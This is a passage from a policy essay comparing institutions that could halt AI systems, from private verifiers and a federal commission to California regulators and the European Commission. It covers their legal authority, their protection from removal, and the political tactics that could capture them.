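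Wilf-Townsend accepts that licence reviews would allow political influence, but expects them to be less frequent than the daily direction a president can give an agency. Long licences and a formal process for ending them would help by giving the verifier security of tenure as an organisation. This may be easier to defend in court than a commissioner's tenure if the verifier only measures, but it would then have no power to stop anything.

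Giving verifiers more power raises the legal problem again. One proposal would create a body modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. The new body's rules would bind AI companies, but a government agency could direct or veto its actions, so the president could control it through the agency. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because of how its officials get their power. If courts agree, a private body with the power to halt AI systems would be at serious risk of being struck down too.

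Companies could also capture private verifiers. Wilf-Townsend cites a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

The same difference determines whether the government could pack the system by adding verifiers. Suppose it adds one lenient verifier to ten strict ones. If companies choose their own verifier, they can all go to the lenient one, so a single new licence is enough to capture the system. If assignment is random, the lenient verifier gets only about one model in eleven. Random assignment is therefore a more important protection than the number of verifiers, though the government could still weaken it by licensing many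 lenient ones.

A reader commenting on Freedman's article asks why an administration would honour a measurement it dislikes. It might not, but Freedman's best answer is that Congress, the states and the public could also see the published results, so an administration could not make them disappear by ignoring them. Private verification is therefore a useful source of evidence for a shutdown board, but not a substitute for one.

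### Presidential control with outside checks

Other writers accept that the president will control federal agencies and rely on other institutions to limit what those agencies do. The American Enterprise Institute writes, "No president governs alone," and points out that Congress defines each agency's authority and courts review its use. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, disagrees with the ruling but thinks it changes little. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, welcomes the ruling, arguing that officials had wrongly been protected from presidential removal for decades.

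These checks work better against an unlawful shutdown order than against a failure to issue one. When the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, a federal court blocked the designation. But in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so people endangered by an AI system usually cannot force an agency to act against it.

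Congress could take power back from an agency or order it to act, but the president could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A 2025 executive order also requires independent agencies to send major regulations to the White House for review, and the National Law Review notes that the president can now enforce this by removing officials who refuse.

### State regulators

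*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, so it does not govern how states protect their own officials. California voters elect the state's attorney general, who supervises OpenAI's nonprofit, every four years. Neither the president nor the governor can dismiss the attorney general, but voters can by recall and the legislature can by impeachment.

An elected office can still fall vacant and be filled by appointment. In 2021 California Attorney General Xavier Becerra left to join President Biden's cabinet, and the governor chose his successor with the legislature's approval. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to change the office's decisions, but an attractive job offer could remove an official whom nobody can dismiss. Poland's government reportedly used similar offers on constitutional judges.

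California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't give anyone the power to halt a model, which a shutdown board would need.

State regulators can stop some AI systems in other ways. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The governor can dismiss the head of that department at will, so it is no better protected from the governor than a federal agency is from the president.

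California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, is much better protected. The governor appoints its five members for staggered six-year terms with the state senate's approval. Only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of both houses, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. These rules are in the state constitution, so an ordinary law cannot change them. A state could give an AI commission the same protection, but Congress probably can no longer do so for a federal one.

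The federal government could instead try to take away a state regulator's power. Days after *Slaughter*, the FTC asserted in a policy statement that its founding law could override some state AI laws, while acknowledging that the law does not say so. Branch sees this as an early sign of an agency aligning itself with the president who can dismiss its members. Courts may reject the FTC's claim, because the Supreme Court has held that agencies have no special authority to decide when federal law overrides state law.

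Congress could override state laws more securely. Several proposals would exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds little agreement among experts on what that means. A law that singles out AI, as SB 53 does, would presumably not qualify. An elected attorney general could then remain in office but lose the power to use that office against an AI company.

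States can also license verifiers, which would keep the president from controlling the licences. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for state-approved verifiers. Federal law could override these arrangements too.

### The European Commission

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission clearer authority over advanced models than any US agency has. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

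Each of the 27 member states proposes one European commissioner. The European Parliament votes on the whole team, and national leaders then appoint it for five years. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, and a government cannot recall the one it proposed. The Parliament can dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can make an individual member resign. The Court of Justice can also remove a member for serious misconduct.

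| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | Which court can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal AI commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, at will | Federal courts |
| Private verifier under Freedman's plan | Its owners, subject to accreditation | Probably CAISI, by withdrawing accreditation | Federal courts, if the law allows an appeal |
| California attorney general | Voters | Voters or the legislature | State and federal courts |
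| California Public Utilities Commission | The governor, with the state senate's approval | Two-thirds of both houses, for cause | State appeal courts, and federal courts on federal law |
| European Commission | National leaders, after a vote in Parliament | Two-thirds of Parliament for the whole body, or its president for one member | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice |

No single government could pack the European Commission, because other governments propose the other members. Its president is a more realistic target. A faction that controlled the president could threaten to dismiss the commissioner responsible for AI or give the work to someone else. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is a department of the Commission, and its staff have no separate power to order a recall.

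A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, which can suspend the decision while it hears the case. Forcing the Commission to act would be much harder, because under the AI Act it "may" request a recall but does not have to. As in the United States, the courts are more useful for keeping a system running than for getting it stopped.

### The five tactics compared

| Tactic | Federal AI commission | Private verifiers | California's utilities commission | European Commission |
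|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding members | Congress, by law | The licensing office, by approving lenient firms | Voters, by amending the state constitution | National leaders, unanimously |
| Removing members | The president | The licensing office | Two-thirds of both houses, for cause | Parliament or the Commission's president |
| Leaving seats empty | The president or the Senate | The licensing office, by approving too few firms | The governor or the state senate | National governments, unanimously |
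| Changing powers or procedure | Congress, or the president through White House review | Whoever sets the testing standards | State legislators, or Congress by overriding state law | EU legislators |
| Threatening | The president, with dismissal | Companies and the licensing office | The federal government, with lawsuits or lost funding | Companies and foreign governments |

A federal AI commission would be the easiest of these bodies to capture by changing its members. Adding seats would take an act of Congress, but a president could get the same result by dismissing opponents and leaving their seats empty. The president's party would need a Senate majority only to appoint replacements.

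Removing members of California's utilities commission or the European Commission, or adding seats to either, would be much harder because several institutions would have to cooperate. Both bodies are more exposed to threats and to changes in their powers. In December 2025, for example, the US president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A foreign government could similarly threaten the EU with tariffs for recalling a model made by one of that country's companies.

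Their authority also has limits that a federal agency's need not have. California's utilities commission can stop a taxi service but not the training of a model. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but the developer could keep using it internally in the United States.
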